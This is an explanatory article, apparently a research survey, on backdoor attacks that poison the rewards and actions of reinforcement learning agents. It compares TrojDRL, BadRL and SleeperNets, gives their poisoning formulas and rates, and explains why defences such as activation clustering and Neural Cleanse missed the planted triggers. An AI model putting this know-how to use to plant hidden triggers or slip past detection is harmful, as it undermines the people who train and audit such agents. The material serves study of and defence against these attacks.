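# Static and dynamic reward poisoning in reinforcement learning, and whether altered actions are easier to detect

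## How an attacker can tamper with a reinforcement learning agent's training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, gets a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Agents that use deep neural networks can learn from raw screen or camera images, and researchers have applied them to video games, robots, self-driving cars and stock trading.

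In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the agent behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears, and then does what the attacker wants. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) gave one of the first demonstrations, on Atari video games. Later attacks differ from it mainly in how they set the false rewards and whether they also change the agent's actions. Changing actions is contentious. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) argues that it makes attacks easier to detect, and compares its own attack with a version of TrojDRL that leaves actions alone.

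### The training loop

In the Atari game Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes networks trained to play this and six other games using only the screen, the score, the end-of-game signal and the list of legal actions. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, which in this paper is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It picks an action $a_t$: left, right, serve, or do nothing ("no-op"). The emulator then runs the game forward and returns a new screen and a reward $r_t$, the change in score.

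The agent receives an observation, which is a picture of the game, rather than the emulator's internal state. Papers on backdoors mostly use "observation" and "state" interchangeably, but the difference matters for an attacker because adding a patch to the picture changes what the agent sees without changing the game's state, such as the position of the ball.

The agent's policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

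$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for breaking a brick twenty steps from now adds about 0.82 to the current return.

The discussion below uses two averages of the return. The state value $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. When the ball is dropping towards the left edge, moving left has a high $Q$ and no-op a low one, because a lost ball means fewer bricks later. An attacker who wants the agent to choose no-op there has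 to make it look like the best choice.

### What DQN and PPO store

The agent cannot look up $V$ or $Q$. It estimates them from a record of past steps, and many attacks edit that record.

Mnih and colleagues introduced deep Q-learning, or DQN, which stores every step as a tuple $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in a replay memory. Theirs held the most recent one million frames. The algorithm keeps drawing random batches of 32 steps from this memory, and for each one it moves its estimate of $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards

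$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

An agent can use a single step in many updates, so altering that step can affect all of them. If the attacker adds 3 to $r_t$, the update target rises by 3. If the attacker instead replaces $a_t$ with another action, the agent credits the whole target to that other action.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, keeps its data for a much shorter time. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set it out, several copies of the agent each play a fixed number of steps under the current policy. The algorithm then estimates an advantage for every step, makes several passes over the batch, and gathers fresh data. The advantage estimates come from terms of the form

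$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which the algorithm adds up over later steps with decaying weights. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. To keep any one batch from pushing the policy too far, PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2.

A doctored step therefore stays in PPO's data for only one batch, though the attacker can doctor the next batch too. Because each advantage estimate includes later rewards, a fake reward at step $t$ also changes the estimates for the steps just before it, where no trigger was visible. Unless the attacker corrects for this, the agent may learn to steer towards situations in which the trigger tends to appear.

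### What a backdoor attacker wants

Kiourti and colleagues used a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the latest frame as their trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) uses the same kind of patch as its standard example, alongside triggers that unfold over several steps. The target action is the action the attacker wants the agent to take whenever the trigger is present, such as no-op in Breakout. A poisoned step is a training step in which the attacker has inserted the trigger and changed other data, and the poisoning rate is the share of such steps. Kiourti and colleagues needed as few as 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025%.

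*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes action-level backdoors, where each trigger maps to one target action, from policy-level backdoors, where the attacker wants the agent to follow a whole alternative policy. Only action-level attacks are relevant here.

Write $\delta(s)$ for state $s$ with the trigger inserted (no relation to $\delta_t$ above), $a^+$ for the target action, and $\pi^+$ for the policy that comes out of poisoned training. The attacker then has two goals:

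1. Attack success: $\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$ should be close to 1 across states, whatever the consequences for the game.
2. Preserved benign return: in the untampered game, $V_{\pi^+}(s)$ should be close to $V_\pi(s)$, where $\pi$ is a policy from clean training.

Each goal has its own metric. The attack success rate is how often the trained agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. In SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues compute it by generating a normal episode, adding the trigger to every observation, and measuring the probability that the agent takes the target action. Benign return is the total reward the trained agent earns on its intended task without the trigger.

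Attack success rate and benign return are each easy to maximize alone. If the attack's target action in Breakout is no-op, an agent that always chooses no-op has a perfect attack success rate but is useless, and an agent nobody attacked has a perfect benign return. The success rate also doesn't measure harm, since standing still for a moment in Breakout often has no effect on the score. But in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoored agent averages 244 without the trigger and −883 once the trigger makes it fire its main engine continuously, compared with −175 for a policy that picks actions at random.

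### "Stealth" usually means benign return

Papers in this field usually call an attack stealthy when it meets the second goal, preserved performance. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in SleeperNets that stealth can be defined in several ways, and they choose this definition because earlier work used it. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most established definition. Ma and colleagues use a somewhat stricter one in UNIDOOR, which requires the poisoned policy's action probabilities to match the clean policy's when the trigger is absent, but they still measure it mainly by a normalised return.

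The victim might still detect the attack by looking at the training data. A very simple check would flag any reward outside the reward bounds, the lowest and highest rewards the untampered environment can give. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato plotted rewards from two earlier attacks on the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally run from 0 to 1, and found values as high as +6 and as low as −5. An agent can still play Q\*bert well after such training, which makes the attack stealthy in the usual sense, but its training log contains many rewards that the untampered game could not have produced.

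In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues defined stealth more broadly, also requiring the attacker to poison as few states as possible and keep fake rewards within the normal range. Later definitions mostly dropped the reward requirement.

### What the attacker can touch, and when

An attacker can alter the observation, the reward, the action, or the transition, which is how the environment moves from one state to the next. Nearly every attack that uses a trigger edits the observation, because the trigger has to appear somewhere in training. Most also edit the reward. An attack is called reward-only if it changes observations and rewards but never actions.

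Attacks also differ in when the attacker chooses what to change. In an inner-loop attack, the attacker decides at each step during the episode. The attacker sees the screen before the agent does, adds the patch, watches the agent's choice and then sets the reward, without knowing how the episode will turn out. In an outer-loop attack, the attacker edits the record after the episode ends and before the agent learns from it. By then the attacker knows all the rewards that followed each step, and can use them to estimate each state's value and choose which steps to poison. The edited episode then goes into the replay memory in DQN, or is used directly to compute the advantage estimates in PPO.

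Timing also determines whether the recorded action is a response to the trigger patch. In an inner-loop attack it is, because the agent sees the patch before acting. In an outer-loop attack, the attacker adds the patch after the agent has acted on the clean picture, so the action is unrelated to the patch.

In SleeperNets (2024), Rathbun and colleagues say that an outer-loop attacker needs no more access than an inner-loop one. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), Rathbun, Lin and colleagues write that outer-loop attacks often require malware with direct access to the memory of the victim's machine. These statements can both be true because they concern different attackers. An attacker who has already broken into the training machine can edit data at either stage, but one who only publishes a simulator for others to train in can interfere only while it runs. The simulator's publisher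 may not even see the rewards, since victims who use common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo often compute them in their own code.

That last attacker can alter only the transition. In Daze, a 2026 attack, if the agent doesn't take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for the next few steps. This leads to poor rewards without the attacker falsifying them.

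### Forced and rewritten actions

An attacker can change an agent's action in two ways. With a forced action, the attacker replaces the agent's choice before the environment executes it, so the consequences of the replacement really occur. With a rewritten action, the attacker changes the stored record after the episode, so the environment never executed the action that the record shows. The stronger version of TrojDRL forces actions. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato's attack, Q-Incept, rewrites them, and the three researchers note this difference from TrojDRL.

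Say the ball is dropping to the left, the agent chooses left, and the target action is no-op.

| Case | Agent chose | Environment executed | Action in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | left | left | left |
| Forced action | left | no-op | no-op |
| Rewritten action | left | left | no-op |
| Daze, after the agent ignores a trigger | left | a random action | left |

If the attacker forces a no-op, the paddle stays still and the agent misses the ball. The record correctly shows what happened in the game but wrongly implies that the agent chose the no-op. If the attacker instead lets the agent move left and changes the recorded action to no-op, the agent saves the ball and the no-op appears to have caused the save. This makes the target action look better than it is, which forcing cannot do because it exposes the agent to the action's real results. PPO's update also uses the probability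 the old policy gave to the stored action. If the training code saved that probability during play, it is the probability of "left", and the attacker must change it too or leave a mismatch with the recorded action.

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset with no environment running, so an attacker can only rewrite the recorded data, not force the agent's actions. The attack in *CS-GBA* (2026) inserts a trigger into selected entries of such a dataset, replaces the action with a malicious one, and sets the reward to the 75th percentile of rewards in the clean data.

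### Reward rule and action changes are separate choices

Static reward poisoning replaces the reward at a poisoned step with a preset value, such as $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. Dynamic reward poisoning sets the reward from an estimate of the agent's future return, so the reward varies with state and policy. The basic rule in SleeperNets starts with 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for the target action is 1 − 4.95 = −3.95 if the next state has a value of 5, and 1 if it has a value of 0.

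Neither rule mentions changing actions. "Dynamic" does not mean "changes actions", and "static" does not mean "leaves them alone". All four combinations exist:

| | Actions left alone | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Static reward | TrojDRL, weaker version | TrojDRL, stronger version (forced); Q-Incept and *CS-GBA* (rewritten) |
| Dynamic reward | SleeperNets | SleeperNets as Ma and colleagues ran it in 2026 |

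Q-Incept counts as static here even though it estimates action values. It uses those estimates to choose which steps to poison and which actions to rewrite, but it sets the reward at a poisoned step to the highest or lowest the attacker has seen so far. UNIDOOR is harder to classify. Its attacker rewrites actions and adjusts the size of the fake reward during training, but at any given moment that size is the same for every state. Daze is not in the grid because it has no reward rule.

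The distinction between attack channels is easy to confuse with the distinction between static and dynamic rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, for example, compare Daze with TrojDRL and Q-Incept, which they describe as methods that manipulate both actions and rewards, and with SleeperNets, which they describe as the leading dynamic method. Both labels are fair, but a reader could mistake them for opposites because the first describes which channels the attacker alters and the second describes the rule for altering rewards.

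In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues added an action-tampering module to all four attacks they tested, including SleeperNets, because the target action otherwise occurred too rarely. The success rates they report for SleeperNets are therefore for a version that changes actions, not for the reward-only attack of 2024.

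## TrojDRL: the same attack with and without control of the agent's actions

TrojDRL originally had two versions, one that forces the agent's actions and one that leaves them unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues called the attackers "strong" and "weak" respectively, and first distinguished them by who runs the training.

The strong attacker is an outsourced trainer. A client without enough computing power, or without an environment to train in, pays a cloud provider to train the agent or downloads a finished one. The agent and the environment both run on the attacker's machines during training, so the attacker can change the observations, actions and rewards that pass between them. The weak attacker supplies only the environment, for instance a simulator with hidden code in it, and the client trains the agent on its own machines. This attacker controls the observations and rewards but can't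 change the action that the client's model picked. Neither attacker can alter the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

Kiourti and colleagues treated the cases separately for two reasons. When the client runs the training, the weak attacker has no access to the model's choice of action, and stealth matters more because the client can watch. A watchful client might notice any kind of tampering, so neither reason depends on altered actions being easier to detect than altered rewards. Rathbun and colleagues added the argument about detection five years later, in SleeperNets.

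### How the attack works

Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic agent, which has two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the state value $V(s)$. A poisoned step in the targeted attack, where the attacker has a particular action in mind, goes like this:

1. The attacker stamps the trigger patch on the picture before the agent sees it. This happens at regular intervals throughout training, at about one state in every 4,000.
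2. The agent looks at the doctored picture and picks an action.
3. The strong attacker replaces that action, using the target action at one poisoned step and some other valid action at the next, so that each kind makes up half the total. The weak attacker skips this step.
4. The environment executes the action.
5. The attacker overwrites the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a_t = a^+ \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

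This is static reward poisoning with $c = 1$. The attacker gives the same rewards whether the ball is about to hit the floor or bouncing at the top of the screen.

The strong attacker uses half of a small budget to force actions other than the target because the actor learns from advantages, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, rather than from raw rewards. For simplicity, this explanation ignores rewards that arrive after the poisoned step. If the attacker always paired the patch with the target action and a reward of +1, the critic would learn that any picture with the patch is worth about 1. The target action's advantage would then be about 1 − 1 = 0, and training would stop pushing the agent towards it. If half the poisoned steps instead pair the patch with other actions and a reward of −1, the critic's estimate settles near 0, which gives the target action an advantage of about +1 and every other action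 about −1.

The weak attacker can't set this mix, because it depends on how often the agent picks the target action. Breakout has four actions, so an agent that still plays at random picks the target a quarter of the time, and its average reward at poisoned steps is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. That gives the target action an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5, a large enough difference to learn from. But if the agent almost never picks the target action, nearly every poisoned step earns −1 and the critic's value estimate for those steps approaches −1. The other actions then have an advantage near zero, and the agent has very few rewarded examples to learn from. A strong attacker avoids this problem by forcing the agent to take the target action.

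Kiourti and colleagues also built an untargeted attack, for an attacker who only wants the agent to play badly. At each poisoned step, the attacker forces a random action and sets the reward to +1. The agent learns that every action is equally good when the patch is present, so it acts almost at random. This attack took more poisoning, between 80,000 and 320,000 states depending on the game.

### What made the attack fail

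In the version of their paper published in 2020, Kiourti and colleagues showed several ways the attack on Breakout could go wrong. It failed when they left out the −1 rewards, as the argument about advantages would suggest. It also failed when they bunched the 20,000 poisoned states together at the beginning, middle or end of training. When they poisoned a million states, or 1.25% of the total, the agent never learned to play Breakout properly.

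The result about −1 rewards matters when reimplementing the attack because the published pseudocode appears to contain an error. One line calls the reward-changing function only when the action matches the target, so a literal implementation would never assign a −1 and would reproduce the variant that failed. The text and the function itself both include the −1.

The attacker is also supposed to keep fake rewards within the normal range. Kiourti and colleagues assume rewards normalised to lie between −1 and 1, so the most extreme fake rewards allowed are +1 and −1. This requirement is loose because a particular game may use only part of that range. In Breakout, for example, the score never goes down, so the untampered game could not give a reward of −1, and a check against the game's own reward bounds would flag that reward.

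### Forcing actions made little difference on Breakout

In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues tested TrojDRL on six Atari games. With 0.025% of training states poisoned, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they played about as well as clean agents.

TrojDRL measured harm by starting at a random moment in a game, adding the trigger to every state from then on, and counting the states until the agent lost a life. On Breakout, the mean was 24 states for the strong attacker's agents, 26 for the weak attacker's, and 723 for a clean agent. The ball takes about 20 states to travel between paddle hits, so the poisoned agents tended to miss it at roughly the first opportunity after the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the strong attacker's agents lasted 660 states, the weak attacker's 621, and the clean agent 613.

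So on Breakout, control over the agent's actions bought the attacker almost nothing. The 2020 paper has the same comparison for five games:

| Game | Strong attacker (forces actions) | Weak attacker (reward-only) | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 822 |
| Q\*bert | 34 | 35 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 274 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 664 |

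*Mean number of triggered states before the agent lost a life.*

The exception is Space Invaders, where the weak attacker's agent survived nearly twice as long, although both averages have standard deviations of more than 90 states. The strong attacker also did somewhat better on Q\*bert when measured by points. While the trigger was on, its agent gained an average of 70 points before losing a life, compared with 658 for the weak attacker's agent and 7,890 for a clean one. Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a building, shows why Kiourti and colleagues reported points as well as survival. Triggered agents stayed alive for most of a clean agent's lifespan but scored nothing, while the clean agent scored 13,870.

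These results show that a reward-only attack can work nearly as well as the stronger one with very few poisoned steps. Forced actions may still help in other environments. These games have few actions, so the agent often picks the target action by chance, which is when a weak attacker needs the least help. Rathbun and colleagues also later found that Breakout and Q\*bert are unusually easy to backdoor.

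### Why activation clustering missed the backdoor

Kiourti and colleagues then tested defenses that other researchers had designed for image classifiers. One of these, activation clustering, assumes that a backdoored network gives the attacker's chosen label either because the picture belongs to that class or because it contains the trigger. The defender runs the training pictures through the network, records the activity in its last layer, and uses an algorithm to sort the pictures that got the same label into two groups based on that activity. If there is a backdoor, one group should contain the pictures with the trigger.

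This requires the training data, so a client who has outsourced the training cannot use it. Only a client facing the weak attacker could try it. Kiourti and colleagues tried it on a backdoored Breakout agent, and it failed for two reasons.

The first is that, with one poisoned state in every 4,000, the triggered pictures are too few to form a group of their own. The second has to do with how agents differ from classifiers. Even when the researchers put together a sample in which 10% of the pictures had the trigger, the method split the clean pictures in two and put the triggered ones inside one of the halves. The researchers attribute this to a game-playing agent already having more than one reason for choosing the same action on clean pictures. A Breakout agent, for example, might stay still because the paddle is in the right place or because the ball is still far away. Asking for three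 groups instead of two did separate out the triggered pictures, but the researchers could only tell because they knew which ones they had poisoned.

Another method, Neural Cleanse, did better. It needs only the trained network and searches for a small patch that would make the network give a particular output. On the targeted Breakout agent it recovered something close to the real trigger, and Kiourti and colleagues accept that a defender could reasonably claim to have detected the attack. It failed on the untargeted agent, which has no single target action for the search to find. Kiourti and colleagues write in their summary that existing defences are not effective in reinforcement learning, which is a little stronger than this result supports.

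One method examines how the network responds to pictures, and the other tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neither looks for altered actions or rewards in the training log, so TrojDRL's defence experiments can't show whether the strong attacker is easier to catch than the weak one. Most later work has the same limitation. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) points out that existing detection methods for these agents concentrate on finding triggers in the observations.

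### BadRL: poisoning the states where a mistake costs most

TrojDRL poisons on a fixed schedule, regardless of what is happening in the game. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) argued in *BadRL* that this wastes much of the attacker's budget. If the attacker makes a Breakout agent stand still just before the ball lands, the agent loses a life, but if the ball is still far away, the agent has time to move into position afterwards.

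BadRL measures this with an "attack value", the amount the agent would lose by taking the target action instead of the best one:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^+)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the untampered environment and $Q^*$ gives its action values. Suppose moving right is the best action and is worth 6. If standing still is worth 5.9 because the ball is far off, the attack value is 0.1. If the ball is about to land and standing still is worth 2, the attack value is 4.

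The attacker also chooses a fixed "source action" to replace, such as moving right. When a state arrives, the attacker checks whether a good player would take the source action there. If so, the attacker computes the attack value, adds it to a running list, and poisons the state only if the value is in the top $k$% of the list. Poisoning stops once the budget runs out. After training, the attacker uses the same test to decide when to show the trigger, so the agent sees it rarely and only when the attack value is high.

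BadRL's poisoned steps closely follow TrojDRL's. A strong attacker forces the target action on even-numbered steps and another action on odd-numbered ones, with a positive reward for the first and an equally large negative reward for the second. TrojDRL always uses a reward size of 1, but BadRL uses the smallest positive reward that the task gives, to disturb the reward function as little as possible. The rule is still static, because BadRL uses estimates of future return to decide which states to poison but uses the same reward size in all of them.

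BadRL also replaces the hand-made trigger patch with one tuned so that the network updates that teach the backdoor resemble those that teach the game. This is meant to make ordinary training reinforce the backdoor, which it might otherwise gradually erase.

### What BadRL's attacker needs to know

To compute attack values, the attacker needs a good estimate of $Q^*$ before the attack begins. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker has a simulator of the clean environment and can run it for as long as necessary. They give the example of an attacker who targets a self-driving car and collects data by driving their own car around similar streets.

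Rathbun and colleagues object that this amounts to full access to the victim's environment, which an attacker is unlikely to have if the environment is proprietary. The objection is weaker for Atari, where anyone can download the games, than for a company's private model of its warehouse. Their second objection, that tuning the trigger requires gradients from the agent's own policy network, is harder to answer. Cui and colleagues call their attack "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses, but an outsider who can't see the network would have no gradients for tuning the trigger.

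BadRL also changes what "weak" means. In TrojDRL, the weak attacker is an outsider who supplies an environment. BadRL's weak attacker doesn't change actions, but keeps the simulator and the tuned trigger. With that much access to the victim's network, this attacker looks more like TrojDRL's outsourced trainer who has chosen not to change the actions. BadRL uses "weak" mainly to describe which data the attacker changes, rather than who runs the training.

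### What BadRL measured

Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with TrojDRL on four Atari games, using the same poisoning rate for both attacks, 0.003% on Pong and Breakout and 0.002% on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. BadRL's attack success rate was 100% on all four games. TrojDRL's was 99% on Pong but only 27% on Breakout, 35% on Q\*bert and 16% on Space Invaders.

These results don't contradict the 99% to 100% that Kiourti and colleagues reported, because TrojDRL had roughly a tenth of its original budget. The success rates for BadRL and TrojDRL also come from different test states. Cui and colleagues count how often the agent takes the target action in the states where the attacker shows the trigger, which are carefully chosen for BadRL and are whichever states come next for TrojDRL.

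The difference in harm was even larger. On Breakout, BadRL cut the agent's score by 85% while showing the trigger in 0.47% of states, whereas TrojDRL cut it by 3% with the trigger in 1.04% of states.

BadRL differs from TrojDRL in several ways at once, so this comparison can't show which change mattered. A second experiment on Breakout is more useful, because it removes one part of BadRL at a time:

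| Version of BadRL | 0.3% poisoned | 0.03% poisoned | 0.003% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: forced actions, tuned trigger | 100% / 24% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| Weak: actions left alone, tuned trigger | 100% / 53% | 82% / 96% | 88% / 99% |
| Forced actions, hand-made trigger | 100% / 0.2% | 93% / 84% | 4% / 98% |

*Attack success rate / benign return as a share of a clean agent's.*

At the lowest poisoning rate, BadRL's success rate was about 12 percentage points lower when it did not alter the agent's actions. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning the target action's advantage less efficiently, which fits the account above that a weak attacker has to wait for the agent to try the target action. The size of the gap is uncertain because the weak version's success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points across five training runs. Its success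 rate also rose when the poisoning rate fell from 0.03% to 0.003%, which is hard to explain as a real effect.

Success fell much further, from 100% to 4%, when the attacker went back to a hand-made trigger but still forced actions and chose the most damaging states. That is lower than TrojDRL's 27% at the same poisoning rate, so choosing the most damaging states did not by itself make the backdoor easier to learn. It may well have made it harder, because the agent loses the most by taking the target action in those states.

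With heavy poisoning (0.3%, the left-hand column), all three versions reached 100% success but badly damaged the agent's normal play, much as TrojDRL did with a million poisoned states. Forcing actions made the damage worse. The agent kept 24% of a clean agent's return under the strong version and 53% under the weak version.

Cui and colleagues also tested two defences against the full attack. Neural Cleanse, which had found TrojDRL's patch on Breakout, identified two places on the screen, both wrong. The other defence tries to remove triggers from observations by keeping only the features that clean pictures share. It had worked against TrojDRL, but BadRL's success rate stayed at 100%. Both results concern the tuned trigger. Cui and colleagues, like Kiourti and colleagues, did not test whether a client could notice the forced actions.

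## SleeperNets: rewards that depend on the agent's expected return

In TrojDRL and BadRL, the attacker uses fake rewards of the same size at every poisoned step, however much the agent stands to gain or lose afterwards. In SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues prove that such static rewards can fail in two ways. They design an attack that adjusts its rewards to what the agent expects to earn later and never changes the agent's actions.

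### When later rewards outweigh the fake one

The first proof uses an environment with one real decision, in a state called "Start". The target action ends the episode. The other action, $a_1$, leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent earns a reward of $c$ at every step forever. The attacker inserts the trigger at Start and applies the usual static rule, which gives $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other.

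Suppose $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent takes the target action, it gets 1 and the episode ends. If it takes $a_1$, it loses 1 at first, then earns 1 on every later step, which is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$. The total is 8, so the agent does better by ignoring the trigger.

In general, $a_1$ beats the target action when

$$-c + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} > c,$$

which holds for any $\gamma$ above 2/3. The published proof gives a threshold of 1/2 instead. Its sum appears to start one step too early, counting the first reward in Survive at full value, which would give 9 rather than 8 in the example above. In their later paper on Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues value a similar stream of rewards at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and that is the discounting that leads to 2/3. The conclusion stands either way, because the proof only needs some discount factor at which the target action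 loses, and common choices such as 0.99 are far above both thresholds.

The proof fixes $c$ first and then chooses an environment where it fails. A real attacker can usually choose $c$ to suit the environment. If Survive always gives a reward of 1 and the attacker rarely inserts the trigger, $c = 5$ is enough, since the target action then yields 5 and $a_1$ yields about −5 + 9 = 4. The proof therefore shows that no single value of $c$ works in every environment, but not that static rewards must fail in any particular one.

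However, raising $c$ also makes Survive more attractive, because the trigger can appear there too, and the agent then collects $+c$ for taking the target action without giving up any reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a poisoning rate above about 2%, no value of $c$ is large enough in this environment, though most attacks poison at a far lower rate.

### When fake rewards spoil normal play

The second proof concerns benign return. The agent chooses between a "Fast" path, which passes through one state before the finish, and a "Slow" path, which passes through two. Both end in a reward of $c$. Without tampering, Fast is better because the reward comes sooner.

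Now suppose the attacker inserts the trigger in a fraction $\beta$ of states, and the agent has learned to take the target action there and collect $+c$. Each state along the way then brings an average bonus of $\beta c$, and the Slow path has one more of them:

$$Q(\text{Slow}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c, \qquad Q(\text{Fast}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c.$$

With $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.1$, Slow is worth about 1.043 and Fast about 0.998. In the clean environment they are worth 0.857 and 0.903. The attack therefore teaches the agent to take the worse path even when there is no trigger at Start.

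Slow is the better choice whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. A poisoning rate of 10% is much higher than attackers normally use, and at 0.5% the discount factor would have to exceed 0.995. But this assumes that the fake reward is no larger than the real reward for finishing. If the reward for finishing is $r$ instead of $c$, Slow is better when $\beta c > (1-\gamma) r$, so a large $c$ can make up for a small $\beta$. In one experiment, Rathbun and colleagues use $c = 40$ with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which makes the average bonus 0.2 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Slow would then be the better choice for any finishing reward below 20.

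A static attacker cannot always avoid both problems, because a larger $c$ helps the fake reward outweigh future rewards but also increases the bonus that distorts the agent's normal behavior.

### Deriving the dynamic rule

The value of an action in a triggered state is the fake reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next, $\gamma V(s')$. The second part is what defeats static rewards, because it can be much larger for one action than for another. Rathbun and colleagues' solution is to subtract it in advance:

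$$r = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s').$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. When the learning algorithm adds $\gamma V(s')$ back, the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action exactly 0.

Suppose the next state has a value of 9 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward is 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 for the target action and −8.1 for any other. Both rewards are negative, but after the algorithm adds the discounted future value of 8.1, the totals are 1 and 0. In the first counterexample, Survive has a value of 10, so the attacker sets the reward for $a_1$ to −9. This brings the total for $a_1$ to 0, and the target action has the higher total.

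The value of a triggered state is the average of these totals, weighted by how often the agent picks each action:

$$V(\delta(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \delta(s)) \cdot \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] = \pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s)).$$

The value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if the agent always takes the target action. Any policy that maximises return in the tampered environment therefore has a perfect attack success rate. The gap of 1 between the target action and the rest also holds whatever the agent's current policy, so it is there from the start of training.

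This rule alone would damage normal play. A triggered state is worth at most 1, but the same state without the trigger might be worth 9. If an action happens to lead to the triggered version, the action looks much worse than it is. The attacker prevents this by correcting the reward at the previous step:

$$r_{\text{prev}} \leftarrow r_{\text{prev}} - \gamma V(\delta(s)) + \gamma V(s).$$

The first added term subtracts the value of the triggered state, and the second adds back the value of the clean one. If the agent currently takes the target action half the time, the triggered state has a value of 0.5. With a clean value of 9 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the previous reward rises by 8.1 − 0.45 = 7.65. A single poisoned step can therefore leave two unusual rewards in the record, a very low one at the trigger and a very high one just before it.

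With both changes in place, the values of clean states stay exactly as they were. To see why, let $D(s)$ be the difference between a clean state's value in the tampered environment and its value in the original. The corrected rewards cancel out, which leaves

$$D(s) = \gamma \times \text{the average of } D \text{ over the next states}.$$

An average can't be larger than the largest value in it, so the largest difference in any state is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, that difference must be zero. Rathbun and colleagues make the same argument with the eigenvalues of the transition matrix and handle tasks of fixed length separately by working backwards from the last step. In the second counterexample, Slow goes back to 0.857 and Fast to 0.903, so the agent again prefers Fast.

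A policy is therefore optimal on clean states in the tampered environment if and only if it is optimal in the original. Neither proof involves changing an action, and on this basis Rathbun and colleagues state that an attack can succeed without control over actions. They also make the separate claim that altered actions are easier to detect.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, because otherwise the attacker's reward and the environment's own reward would conflict in the same state. Rathbun and colleagues say that an attack can still work if such states are rare. The proofs also assume that each triggered image corresponds to exactly one clean image. A patch that overwrites pixels technically violates this assumption, since two images that differ only under the patch become identical, but a few covered pixels seldom matter to the game.

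A more demanding assumption is that the attacker knows the exact value of every state under the agent's current policy. These values change as the agent learns, so the fake rewards must change too. The attacker must also be able to set rewards of any size, which is impossible if the victim clips rewards to a fixed range.

Finally, the guarantee covers only optimal policies, and training a deep network with PPO is not guaranteed to find one. The proofs hold for very low poisoning rates as well as high ones, but they don't establish how long the agent needs to learn from so few poisoned examples. They also treat a gap of 1 between the target action and the others as sufficient in every environment, although a noisy learner may not detect so small a gap when returns run to hundreds.

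### Estimating values from finished episodes

In practice, the SleeperNets attacker uses the returns the agent earned instead of exact values, so it edits the record after the episode.

The attack works as follows:

1. The agent plays a full episode in the untampered environment.
2. The attacker picks steps from it at random, up to the poisoning rate.
3. For each chosen step $t$, the attacker adds up the discounted rewards that followed, which gives the estimates $\hat V(s_t)$ and $\hat V(s_{t+1})$.
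4. The attacker inserts the trigger into the stored observation $s_t$.
5. The attacker sets the reward to $\pm c - \alpha\gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$, with $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other.
6. The attacker corrects the reward at step $t-1$.
7. The agent learns from the edited episode.

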